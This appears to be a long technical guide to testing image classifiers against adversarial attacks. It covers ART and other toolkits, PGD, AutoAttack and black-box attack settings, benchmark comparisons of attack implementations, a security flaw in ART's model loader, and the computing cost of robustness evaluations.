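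If a tester leaves out the true labels (`y` in the program), ART's gradient attacks use the model's own predictions instead. For an image that the model already gets wrong, the attack then pushes the model away from its wrong answer and sometimes into the right one. A tester who measured only accuracy on the altered images would count that as a success for the model.

PGD, the strong attack, takes 20 steps from each of five random starting points, so it needs up to 100 gradients per image. With steps of 2/255, it can cross the whole range of permitted changes to a colour value, from −8/255 to +8/255, in eight steps. The step size has to suit this range. Steps of 0.1 would carry every value past the limit, so the attack could only jump between the two extremes.

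The name `num_random_init` can mislead a tester who wants restarts. ART starts the attack from the original image when this setting is 0 and from one random point when it is 1, so the attack runs only once with either value.

**Computing robust accuracy.** Suppose 523 images that the model originally got right survive PGD, but the one-step attack fooled the model on four of these, which leaves 519 robust images. The results are

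benign accuracy = 940 / 1,000 = 94.0%

robust accuracy = 519 / 1,000 = 51.9%

attack success rate = (940 − 519) / 940 = 44.8%

The 95% confidence interval for robust accuracy is 48.8% to 55.0%. Since this includes the 50% requirement, the team has to attack more images under the plan.

Sellers edit image files, which store colour levels as whole numbers, but PGD can produce fractions. The team should therefore round the altered images, save them in the format that sellers use, load them again and repeat the count. Compression may undo some attacks. It may also change some colour values by more than the bound allows, so the team should measure the changes again.

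As evidence, the team saves the program, the version numbers of ART and the framework, the model file, the random seeds and the list of chosen images. It should also keep the altered images, because a seed may not reproduce the same attack on different hardware. A thousand of them take up about 12 megabytes, and anyone with the model can use them to confirm the successful attacks without running PGD again.

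For the black-box part of the plan, the team needs an attack such as HopSkipJump, which works from labels alone, because sellers see only the chosen category. The attack's main setting is the number of rounds, and each round can use many queries. To enforce the limit of 100 queries per image, the team can add a counter to the prediction function and stop the attack on an image when it reaches the limit.

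### What ART leaves to the tester

ART can run an attack at almost any bound on almost any sample, but it cannot determine whether either fits the threat the organisation faces. The test plan has to include that judgement and the score needed to pass.

ART's default settings are a poor substitute for a test plan. AutoAttack, a bundle of several attacks, has a default bound of 0.3 (ART's *art.attacks.evasion*). That is almost ten times the marketplace's limit on a scale from 0 to 1, but less than one colour level on a scale from 0 to 255. Two of the extraction attacks default to one query, which is too few to copy a useful image classifier (ART's *art.attacks.extraction*). These values let the code run, but a tester who accepted them could report a model as very weak or completely safe without having tested it properly.

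The name of an attack may not identify what the tester ran. By default, ART's AutoAttack runs PGD, two versions of an automatically tuned PGD, DeepFool and Square Attack. The original AutoAttack runs a different set, which doesn't include plain PGD or DeepFool. A report should name the individual attacks in a bundle as well as the bundle itself.

Adaptive attacks require the most work from the tester. Suppose the marketplace adds a defence that rounds colours to a few levels before classification. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the exact gradient is useless to an attack. By default, ART calculates the gradient as if the defence left the image unchanged (ART's *art.defences.preprocessor*). This works reasonably well if the defence makes only small changes. If the defence rebuilds the whole image, the approximation may point in a useless direction, and the attack will fail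 for reasons that have little to do with the model's robustness. A tester can replace ART's approximation with a better one, but has to understand the defence well enough to write it.

Versions of the toolbox up to 1.20.1 contain a critical security flaw in a component that loads model files, so using it to open a file from an untrusted source puts the test machine at risk.

### Libraries built on ART

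IBM Research developed the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART) for the US Department of Defense. It is part of the department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a programme that produces software for testing AI, and *DATAWorks* gives drones and surveillance as examples of its intended uses.

HEART contains only some of ART's attacks. It adds a common interface for exchanging models, data and results with the programme's other tools, and records information about each assessment. There is also a graphical application for people who write little code. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* follows a fictional engineer who wraps an image model, attacks it with PGD and measures its performance on the altered images, much as in the marketplace test.

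PePR, a library from the University of Lübeck, also wraps ART's attacks. According to PePR's *ART Evasion Attacks*, it supports only those that accept images and work with Keras models, so it leaves out attacks on speech recognition. HEART and PePR both run ART's code, so an error in one of ART's attacks can affect their results too. Getting the same score from ART and HEART is therefore not independent confirmation.

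## Are open toolkits correct and maintained?

HEART and PePR run ART's code, so an independent check of ART needs a library whose developers programmed the attacks themselves. Several such libraries exist, but two versions of the same attack can give very different results. Equally good versions would find roughly the same adversarial examples with the same attack effort.

### How AttackBench scores attacks

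*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine neural networks. The code came from six libraries (ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, Torchattacks and DeepRobust) and from the attacks' inventors. Five networks classified the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and four classified 5,000 random images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. One network in each group had no defence.

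Earlier comparisons often measured attack effort in steps, which favoured some attacks over others. An ordinary step takes one forward pass, in which the network computes its output, and one backward pass, which produces the gradient. Some attacks need more passes per step, and restarts multiply the total. AttackBench counts passes instead and limits each attack to 2,000 per image, forward and backward combined, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary steps.

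AttackBench counts passes with a wrapper around the network, so the attack's code doesn't have to change. Once an attack has used its 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, which stops the attack from making further progress. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example found so far, whereas many implementations return the last altered image even if an earlier one was better. A tester who runs the same code directly can therefore get a worse result than AttackBench did.

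For each image, AttackBench records the smallest change the attack found that fooled the network. Some attacks search for it themselves. Others, such as PGD, work at one perturbation bound, so AttackBench runs them at up to ten bounds. It doubles the bound after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one bound that is too small and one that is large enough, then tries bounds between them.

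These smallest changes give a curve of robust accuracy against ε. The curve starts at the benign accuracy and falls as ε grows, and it falls faster for a better attack. Nobody knows the best possible curve, so AttackBench instead builds a reference curve from the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image.

Let ρ be the benign accuracy and ε₀ the bound at which the reference curve reaches zero. Let A be the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the reference curve. The score is

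optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

If an attack never succeeds, robust accuracy stays at ρ up to ε₀, so the attack's area is ρε₀ and its optimality is 0. An attack that matches the reference on every image has an optimality of 1, or 100%.

Suppose a classifier has a benign accuracy of 94%, and the reference curve falls in a straight line to zero at ε₀ = 10/255. With ε measured in colour levels, ρε₀ is 9.4 and the area under the reference curve, A*, is 4.7. A weaker attack that needs twice as large a change on every image leaves a robust accuracy of 47% at ε₀. The area under its curve is 7.05, so its optimality is (9.4 − 7.05) / (9.4 − 4.7) = 50%.

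The final score for each dataset is the average over the networks. With a limit on the change to each colour value, the best attack on CIFAR-10 scored 97.6%, and AdvLib's version of PGD scored 93.2%. The fast gradient sign method scored 62.9%, and its versions in five libraries gave similar results, probably because such a simple attack leaves little room for differences. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so each missed something that another found.

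An attack can score highly and still miss weaknesses. If all 102 implementations miss the same adversarial examples, the reference curve leaves them out too, and the best attack can still score close to 100%. The benchmark also covers only gradient attacks on image classifiers, so it can't help the marketplace choose a black-box attack.

### Different scores for the same attack

The largest differences in AttackBench concern Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table compares pairs of implementations.

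| Attack and dataset | What the norm limits | Higher score | Lower score | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, CIFAR-10 | The sum of all changes | 90.9% (inventors' code) | 26% (ART) | ART starts from five random points by default, the inventors' code from one |
| Auto-PGD, CIFAR-10 | The largest single change | 97.5% (inventors' code) | 77.5% (ART) | The same |
| Auto-PGD, ImageNet | The largest single change | 97% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (inventors' code) | The two use different measures of the model's error by default |
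| EAD, CIFAR-10 | The sum of all changes | 70% (Foolbox) | 53.3% (ART) | ART used 1,665 backward passes per image, Foolbox 923 |

The fall from 90.9% to 26% is the best-known result here, but it applies only to the norm that adds up all the changes. Cinà and colleagues repeat it in *Evaluating the Evaluators* without naming the norm, which makes the result look more general than it is. Under the marketplace's norm, ART's Auto-PGD scored 20 points lower than the inventors' code.

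Cinà and colleagues attribute the problem to restarts. With 2,000 passes for ten bounds, an attack has about 200 for each. An attack that starts from five points could use 1,000 passes at a bound where it keeps failing, so two such failures would exhaust the limit before it tried smaller bounds that might also have worked. By this account, the mathematics in ART's code is correct, but its default setting suits a different kind of test.

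The marketplace team has fixed its bound at 8/255, so it doesn't need to search through ten bounds. Extra restarts would take more computing time, but they could only help the attack find more adversarial examples. ART's 77.5% therefore doesn't mean that its Auto-PGD would miss 22.5% of the vulnerable images in the marketplace's test. The plan uses plain PGD anyway, and ART's version of it is among neither the five best nor the five worst attacks the researchers list for this norm.

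The ImageNet result shows that the inventors' own code is not always the best choice. A tester who chose the original Auto-PGD to be safe would have run a much weaker attack than AdvLib's. The difference probably came from the measure of error, which the tester can change with a single setting.

It is unclear whether ART still has the same default. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.1* lists a fix to PGD in that version but no change to Auto-PGD. Anyone using a later version should check the number of restarts and set it explicitly, as with any library, because defaults vary widely. Torchattacks, for example, runs Auto-PGD for 10 steps from one starting point by default. In the marketplace's program, PGD takes up to 100 steps per image.

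The researchers also found programming errors that cause crashes, which are at least easy to notice. Foolbox's version of one attack crashed when pulling a change back within the bound, and a Torchattacks attack crashed on certain labels.

### Which projects are still maintained?

A correct attack can stop working when the software it depends on changes. PyTorch and similar frameworks release new versions regularly, and developers have to update their toolkits to match. The study by Owotogbe and colleagues measured how long developers keep up this maintenance, and found only 5 of 28 projects active.

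The researchers started with 11 toolkits from an earlier comparison and found 334 more candidates by searching GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, with 43 search terms. They rejected tutorials, loose collections of scripts and code that only reproduced one paper, and kept 17. Their search covered only Python projects and favoured popular ones, so it may have missed new or specialised tools.

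A project counted as active if anyone had changed its main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Of the 28 projects, 5 were active and 22 were inactive. Microsoft had archived the remaining one, PromptBench, which makes its code read-only.

The active projects were ART, SecML-Torch, SecML Malware, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. ART's latest release, from 7 July 2025, was already too old to qualify, but the rule is based on code changes, not releases. The study dates ART's most recent code change to 2025. If the code has not changed since, ART became inactive under the same rule by the end of June 2026 at the latest.

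The study also estimated how long projects last. For inactive projects, the researchers counted the time from the first code change until 180 days after the last one. The calculation excludes PromptBench and treats the five active projects as having lasted at least until January 2026. The median time to inactivity was 3.39 years, and a project had an estimated 30% chance of still being active after five years. One paragraph of the paper gives a median of 2.89 years without explaining the difference.

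A tool labelled "inactive" may still be usable. It may have a narrow purpose and need few changes once finished, or its developers may be working in a private copy that the study could not see. CleverHans has more than 6,400 stars on GitHub (a star is a user's mark of interest), the most of any project in the study, but nobody had changed its main code since 2023. Its attacks may still run, but there is a risk that they no longer work with a current version of PyTorch, or that nobody will repair a fault that a user reports.

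Active toolkits are not necessarily correct. The original Auto-PGD code is in a project called AutoAttack, which has also had no changes since 2023. On CIFAR-10, that code scored far better than the version in ART, a project with 109 contributors and more than 13,000 recorded changes. Recent activity shows that software is maintained, but a test like AttackBench is needed to show how well an attack works.

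Even an active project's developers may respond slowly to reported issues. ART's developers had closed 903 issues, after an average of 173 days each. The averages for the other four active projects were all under 52 days, though one is based on a single issue. A team with one week can't count on the developers to fix a fault before the deadline, so it needs a second library to switch to.

### A security flaw in ART

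Some teams test models they did not build, such as those from a supplier or a public website. In that case, the model file itself may be an attack on the tester's computer.

NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs on groups of computers. The flaw affects ART up to version 1.20.1. The component loads PyTorch model files in the pickle format, which can contain program code as well as weights. PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting restricts what a file can load, but the component doesn't use it. An attacker who places a malicious file where the component looks for models can run any program on the test machine.

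NIST published the entry on 12 May 2026 without a severity score of its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as critical. releasealert.dev gives 9.8 out of 10 to this flaw and to two others in the same component. In the other two, the component takes text from the test's settings, such as the clip range or the name of the error measure, and runs it as code. These two flaws matter if people outside the team can choose the settings, for example through a web form.

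The marketplace's program doesn't use the Kubeflow component. It gives ART a model that the company trained itself and that is already in memory. But a script that loads an unknown pickle file without the restriction creates the same danger, even if ART doesn't load the file. A team that tests other people's models should ask for files that hold only weights and load them with `weights_only=True`. It should also run the test on a separate machine that has no passwords, no customer data and no connection to the company's network. This separation helps even if the loading code is safe, because a supplier's model often comes with its own code.

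### Choosing a toolkit

Open toolkits mostly cover evasion, which accounts for about 89% of the attacks that Owotogbe and colleagues found in the 28 projects. A team that needs to test for poisoning or model theft therefore has far fewer attacks to choose from. The table compares ART with the main alternatives. The attack counts and the status in January 2026 come from the same study, which did not include the last three tools in the table.

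| Toolkit | Main purpose | Attacks | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | All four kinds of attack, on many kinds of model | 74 | Active |
| Foolbox | Evasion attacks on neural networks in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX | 55 | Inactive, last change in 2024 |
| CleverHans | Standard evasion attacks for research and comparison | 18 | Inactive, last change in 2023 |
| SecML-Torch | Robustness tests of PyTorch networks | 5 | Active |
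| TextAttack | Evasion attacks on text classifiers and similar models | 16 | Inactive, last change in 2025 |
| LLMart | Robustness tests of large language models | 6 | Active |
| Dioptra (NIST) | Running, recording and repeating tests of AI models | – | Not in the study |
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Red-teaming of generative AI, including conversations of several turns | – | Not in the study |
| garak (NVIDIA) | Scanning language models for known weaknesses with ready-made prompts | – | Not in the study |

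Attack counts, such as the 64 given earlier for ART's documentation, are only a rough guide because they depend on whether someone counts each variant separately. A long list of attacks also does little to help a team that needs one good version of PGD.

The tools in the table do not all do the same job. Dioptra helps an organisation track and repeat many tests, but the team still has to choose the attacks. PyRIT and garak send prompts to a model and evaluate the replies, so neither would help with a classifier that sorts photographs into categories. For the marketplace, ART is a reasonable first choice because it offers both the white-box and black-box attacks that the plan needs. Foolbox is a good second choice because its code is independent of ART's. In one of the AttackBench comparisons on CIFAR-10, Foolbox's PGD performed about as well as AdvLib's under the marketplace's norm.

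### Checks that a team can make

The team could check ART's result with a second implementation by attacking the same 1,000 images with Foolbox's PGD, using the same bound, step size, number of steps and number of restarts. In the earlier test, 519 images survived both of ART's attacks. If Foolbox finds adversarial examples for 14 of these, the count falls to 505 and the robust accuracy to 50.5%. A difference of this size could easily come from the random starting points.

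If Foolbox instead fools the model on 90 of the 519, something is probably wrong with one of the two tests. To find out which, the team passes the 90 altered images through the ART wrapper and checks that every colour value lies between 0 and 1, that none has moved by more than 8/255, and that the model gives the wrong label. If the images pass, the weaknesses are real and ART's attack missed them. They count as valid adversarial examples whichever library found them. If the images fail, the Foolbox test probably used a different bound, scale or normalisation.

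Agreement between the two libraries is weaker evidence, because both may run PGD correctly on a model that PGD attacks poorly. Both will then overestimate the model's robustness.

The team can check its attack program by reproducing a published result. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, offers models for download together with their robust accuracy under a strong set of attacks. The team can run its own program on one of these models, using the same perturbation bound as the leaderboard. If the published robust accuracy is 60% and the team tests 1,000 random images, sampling error accounts for about 3 points in either direction. Plain PGD may also give a slightly higher result because it is weaker than the leaderboard's attacks. A result of 62% would therefore be reassuring, while 75% would suggest a fault in the program, such as a bound on the wrong scale.

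The check takes little work and tests every step from loading the images to counting those that survive the attack. It can't show that the attack suits the marketplace's own model, especially if that model has an unusual defence.

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording a toolkit's web address and exact version, the test date and settings, the framework version, and all other software the toolkit depends on. They also suggest preserving the whole software environment, for example as a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The team can then repeat the test two years later, even if the project has shut down.

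A container with ART 1.20.1 will still have the flaw in its Kubeflow component even if a later version fixes it, so the team should use that container only to repeat old results, and only on an isolated machine. To test a new model, the team should install a current version and run the first two checks again, because an update can change a default setting without causing an error message.

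## How much computing does an attack need?

Repeating an attack with Foolbox doubles the computing required. The marketplace's plan also requires the team to double the attack effort and measure how far the score falls. The team has only one GPU and one week, so it needs to know in advance how much GPU time each run will take.

### The cost of a white-box test

Gradient attacks spend almost all their time on gradient steps, each usually one forward and one backward pass. For PGD,

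gradient steps = inputs × restarts × step-size settings × steps per run

hours = gradient steps / (gradient steps per second × 3,600)

Suppose the team attacks 1,000 images from five starting points, at two step sizes, with 200 steps per run. That makes 1,000 × 5 × 2 × 200 = 2,000,000 gradient steps. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so the attack needs four million passes, or 4,000 per image, which is twice the limit in AttackBench.

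An attack's speed depends on the model, the image size and the GPU. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 image models on NVIDIA's H100 and H200, two GPUs built for data centres. Their main deep test took about 78 million gradient steps and 41.03 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour), or roughly 530 steps a second. The main text gives 41.03 GPU-hours as the total for all 42 models. An appendix gives it as the figure for a single model, but that would mean only 13 steps a second, which is implausibly slow for such hardware.

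At 530 steps a second, two million steps take 63 minutes. The table assumes a rental price of €3 an hour, which a team should replace with its provider's current price.

| Test | Gradient steps | Time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack on 10,000 images | 10,000 | 19 seconds | €0.02 |
| PGD on 1,000 images, 5 restarts, 1 step size, 20 steps | 100,000 | 3 minutes | €0.16 |
| PGD on 1,000 images, 5 restarts, 2 step sizes, 200 steps | 2,000,000 | 63 minutes | €3 |
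| The same on 10,000 images | 20,000,000 | 10.5 hours | €31 |

A week at this speed allows 320 million gradient steps, or 32,000 for each of the 10,000 images. Computing power is therefore unlikely to limit the marketplace's team.

Attacks are far slower on classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every image before they classify it. In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025), 100 steps of one attack on such classifiers took about 10 seconds per image on an older GPU, so two million steps would take 56 hours. A model with random outputs also takes more computing to attack, because a single gradient is unreliable. For such models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Doing so would lengthen the one-hour test to 21 hours.

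The team can measure how fast its attack runs by timing 100 steps on one batch of images, with any defence switched on. It should then allow extra computing time for mistakes. The experiments in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) took 459 GPU-hours, but the researchers estimated that the whole project, including failed runs, used about three times as much.

Runs on different images, or with different restarts or step sizes, are independent, so ten GPUs can finish the test in about a tenth of the time for the same rental cost. The steps within each run must happen in order. Certificates and text models need separate calculations, because randomised smoothing may run the model thousands of times per image and text models generate their answers one token at a time.

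More computing doesn't always make a stronger attack. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024), in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, ran ART's attacks on support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, with many combinations of settings. The error an attack caused correlated only weakly with its running time (0.18) and more strongly with its step size (0.54). These figures pool runs at different perturbation bounds and are weak evidence about neural networks, but they support trying a second step size before increasing the number of steps.

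### When a short attack misleads

Teams often save time by running fewer attack steps, and Huang and colleagues measured what this can hide. They took 42 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use, and trained a simple classifier on top of each. The test set had 994 photographs, about ten from each of 100 ImageNet classes. The attacker could change an image by a straight-line distance of at most 0.25, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

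The researchers attacked every model with PGD at 10 steps per run and again at 200. Both tests used five restarts at each of two step sizes, so each image received 100 gradient steps in the short test and 2,000 in the long one. Testing all 42 models took 2.15 GPU-hours with the short test and 41.03 with the long one.

The survival rate covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. An image survived if the correct class still scored higher after the attack than the class that had ranked second on the unaltered image. The survival rate of ViT-B/16, a widely used image model, fell from 60.1% in the short test to 8.4% in the deep one. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points. In all, 17 of the 42 models lost at least 20 points.

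A model's survival rate in the short test did not predict its later loss. The rank correlation between the two was −0.006, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both measures and 0 means the measures are unrelated. A team that chose the model with the highest survival rate in the short test could easily have picked a fragile one.

### How drift gives a warning

The short test does contain a useful warning, which Huang and colleagues call drift. It measures how much further an iterative attack gets than a one-step attack. For each image, let

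- M be the model's margin before the attack, meaning the score of the right class minus that of its closest rival;
- L be the largest fall in the margin that the gradient at the original image predicts within the perturbation bound;
- D₁ be the fall that the one-step attack achieves;
- Dₖ be the largest fall that PGD achieves with k steps per run, or D₁ if that is larger.

Then

drift = (Dₖ − D₁) / L

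Dividing by L makes models comparable even if their scores are on different scales.

For example, the score of the curved toy classifier from the beginning, s = 0.65 + 3u + 0.5v + 10uv, is already a margin, so M = 0.65. With ε = 0.2, the predicted fall from the gradient is at most L = 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. The one-step attack reached a score of 0.35, so D₁ = 0.30. PGD reached 0.05 after two steps, so D₂ = 0.60 and the drift was (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.7 = 0.43.

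At that point the classifier still gave the right answer, so a survival rate would have counted this as a success for the classifier. But by changing direction, PGD had already done twice as much damage as the one-step attack. Two steps later the score was −0.25, the drift had doubled to 0.86 and the answer was wrong.

The full relationship is

M after the attack / L = M / L + (L − D₁) / L − 1 − drift

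The image survives if the result is positive. Drift is the only term on the right that changes when the tester adds steps. A model may survive a short attack because its margin is large or because the one-step attack did less damage than predicted. In the second case, a longer attack may still overcome that shortfall, and high drift is a sign that it has begun to.

The researchers scored each model by the median drift of its correctly classified images in the short test. ViT-B/16 scored 0.68 and DINO ViT-S/16 scored 0.16. Across the 42 models, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss of survival.

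Suppose a team can run the deep test on only 11 of the 42 models. If it picks the 11 with the highest drift, all of them are among the 17 fragile models. The 11 with the highest survival rates, which a team might pick when looking for a model to use, include 5 fragile ones. A random selection of 11 would include between 4 and 5 on average.

The result held up fairly well in other tests. The correlation was 0.88 for 11 models that the researchers had set aside, and 0.82 when they limited how much each colour value could change instead of limiting the straight-line distance. But many of the models are closely related, and when they allowed for this, the 95% confidence interval for the main correlation ran from 0.42 to 0.95.

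Almost none of these models were trained against attacks. Huang and colleagues also tested four that were, and none had lower survival at 200 steps than at 10. This offers limited reassurance because the perturbation bound was small enough to leave all four with large margins. A team with only one model, like the marketplace's, also has no others to rank it against, and the study doesn't give a level of drift at which a model becomes unsafe.

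### Testing in stages

The team can still use the idea by starting with an attack that needs little computing and saving the more demanding ones for the cases where the first result is least reliable. In the study, running the short test on all 42 models and the deep test on 11 would have taken about 13 GPU-hours instead of 41, if each test took the same GPU time on every model. This approach would also have missed six fragile models, so a team with enough computing to run the deep test on every model should do so.

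When testing a single model, the stages narrow down the images. Once a valid attack makes the model misclassify an image, later stages can skip that image without changing the result. In the marketplace's test, the model still classified 519 of 1,000 images correctly after the first two attacks. Running the 200-step test on only those images takes about 1.04 million gradient steps and 33 minutes, roughly half the time needed for all 1,000.

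Testers can also use drift to choose which surviving images to attack first. Huang and colleagues scored each surviving image by its drift minus its remaining margin (also divided by L). Of 21,636 images that survived 10 steps, 7,896 failed at 200. When one image that later failed was compared with one that didn't, the failing image had the higher score 82% of the time.

On five of the models, the researchers increased the attack from 200 steps to 500. Among the images that had survived 200 steps, 79 of the 283 with high drift and a large shortfall in the one-step attack failed at 500 (27.9%). None of the 478 with little drift and a small shortfall failed.

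If the team attacks only the riskiest survivors, it must count the others as surviving, so the robust accuracy it measures is still an upper bound. It can estimate how many successful attacks it is missing by running the full attack on a random sample of the others. The method in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) similarly drops images that look hard to attack while it runs and uses the saved steps on the rest.

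A screen can also detect problems with the test itself. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that runs low-compute checks before its main attacks, including one for a large gap between white-box and black-box results. Such a gap may mean that the gradients are misleading, and if they are, running more PGD steps could waste time.

### Plotting robust accuracy against effort

An effort curve shows when to stop. The horizontal axis gives the number of gradient steps per image, with each mark double the one before, and the vertical axis gives robust accuracy. For each image, the tester records the number of steps after which the model first gave a wrong answer, counting across all restarts. If N is the number of images, then

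robust accuracy at effort e = (images correct before the attack and not yet fooled after e steps) / N

The curve of accuracy against attack steps can only go down, because an image counts as fooled once any attack on it has succeeded. ART's PGD returns only the finished images, so a team using ART can run the attack separately at, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps and combine the successes. Each run takes about half as long as the next, so all four together take less than twice as long as the longest. Every run should use the same images, so that a fall in the curve can't come from a change of sample.

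Huang and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16 give a rough curve.

| Gradient steps per image | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 61.2% |
| 1,000 | 17.4% |
| 2,000 | 8.3% |
| 5,000 | 5.9% |

The last figure comes from a slightly different set of images, on which survival at 2,000 steps was 8.2%. Under the marketplace's plan, a model passes only if doubling the effort lowers its score by less than one point. ViT-B/16 lost 9 points between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, then 2.3 more when the effort was multiplied by 2.5, so a tester following that rule would have had to continue past 2,000 steps per image.

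A model that loses 0.9 points at every doubling would satisfy the rule each time, yet lose 4.5 points over five doublings. It would be safer to require two small losses in a row, or more if the score is close to the pass mark.

How a tester divides the steps also matters, though less. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, compared one run of 100 steps with five runs that split the same total. On all six models, the five short runs found fewer adversarial examples, so robust accuracy was 0.2 to 0.5 points higher. The marketplace's first test, with five runs of 20 steps, might therefore have done slightly better with one run of 100 steps.

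Some attacks need a separate run for each step budget. In Auto-PGD, the total number of steps determines how long the attack explores before it settles on a promising area. Croce and Hein found that with a larger total, it progresses more slowly at first but ends with a stronger attack. Stopping a 400-step run after 100 steps would therefore underestimate what Auto-PGD can do when set to run for 100.

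A flat curve is evidence only about the attack that produced it. In one of Croce and Hein's tests, 100 steps of Auto-PGD left a model with a robust accuracy of 89.48%. Another version of Auto-PGD, which used a different measure of the model's error, reduced it to zero. Once the curve flattens, the team should try another kind of attack before running more steps of the same one.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so testers don't have to tune them for each model. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under each of the four attacks.

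| Part of AutoAttack | How it works | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, untargeted | Aims for any wrong class | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | Aims for each of nine wrong classes in turn | 900 steps |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 900 steps |
| Square Attack | Changes square patches at random and keeps those that help, without using gradients | 5,000 queries |

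For 1,000 images, that comes to at most 1.9 million steps and 5 million queries. A query needs only a forward pass. If that takes a third as long as a gradient step, the whole test takes around two hours at 530 steps a second, or a little more because FAB's steps are slower. The test takes less time if some images fail early.

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models with fixed outputs whose developers had published robustness figures. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. For the remaining model, the developers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient steps per image. That was 19 times as many as AutoAttack used, but their figure was only 0.03 points lower.

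AutoAttack is still the usual reference test for image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), that leaderboard has 98 models for small colour photographs at the marketplace's bound of 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. Researchers often run AutoAttack on a sample of images to save time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, used 1,024 images per model.

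Faster attacks now come close to AutoAttack's results. Xie and colleagues developed the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which tries to raise the probability of the most likely wrong class above that of the right one. On 29 leading RobustBench models, PMA's estimate of robust accuracy was at most 0.4 points above AutoAttack's. Testing one model on 10,000 images with a single RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, took 12 minutes with PMA and 6.2 hours with AutoAttack. The researchers also used PMA to test five models on a million images each, because AutoAttack would have taken about 26 days per model at the same speed.

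PMA combined with targeted Auto-PGD gave slightly lower robust accuracies than AutoAttack on all 29 models, in a quarter of the time. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an attack called BETA was on average 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack and estimated robustness about as well.

To measure how much extra attacks add, Xie and colleagues also ran PMA on ten models and then added 16 other attacks, one after another. On nine of the models, the 16 attacks together lowered robust accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.28 points. On the tenth, which blends the outputs of several networks, they lowered it by 1.36 points. A team whose model has an unusual design therefore has more reason to try extra attacks.

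Another way to save time is to shorten AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images, cut each run from 100 steps to 40 and left out FAB. It argued that attacks on vulnerable images often succeed within fewer steps, and that extra steps make little difference on robust ones. But a shorter test may miss some adversarial examples, and the marketplace's model is so close to its 50% requirement that missing a few could change whether it passes.

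AutoAttack works at one fixed bound, so a team that wants results at five bounds has to run it five times, a limitation that *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also points out. It is too strong to distinguish between undefended models, nearly all of which fell below 10% accuracy in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). It also cannot replace an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences and concluded that fitting an attack to a defence cannot be automated. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommended it as a minimum test.

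For the marketplace, a sensible order is to run PGD on all 1,000 images, then the deeper PGD test on the images where the first attack failed, and then AutoAttack or PMA with targeted Auto-PGD on those where both failed. The whole sequence, including repeats, should take less than a day of GPU time.

### Black-box tests

A black-box attacker has to pay for information with queries. The time and cost of a test depend on how many the service allows and what it charges:

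queries = inputs × queries per input

days = queries / queries allowed per day

fees = queries × price per query

The marketplace's plan allows 100 queries for each of 1,000 images, or 100,000 in all. A tester with one account would need 1,000 days at the site's limit of 100 uploads a day. The team should instead run the test on its own copy of the model, where 100,000 forward passes take about a minute. The copy should process uploads exactly as the live site does.

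Teams that buy predictions from another company may not have a copy of the model. Suppose the supplier accepts ten queries a second and charges €1 per thousand. The 100,000 queries then take 2.8 hours and cost €100. At Square Attack's 5,000 queries per image, the same test takes 5.8 days and costs €5,000. A faster GPU would not shorten the test, so the team should ask the supplier for a higher limit or attack fewer images. It should also ask permission, since thousands of near-identical queries may look like a real attack and get the account blocked.

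A black-box attack may need many queries and still cause fewer errors than a white-box one. In Croce and Hein's tests, one well-known model had a robust accuracy of 53.10% after 5,000 queries of Square Attack and 44.04% after the full AutoAttack suite. Square Attack also needs the model's score for each class, which the marketplace's sellers don't see.

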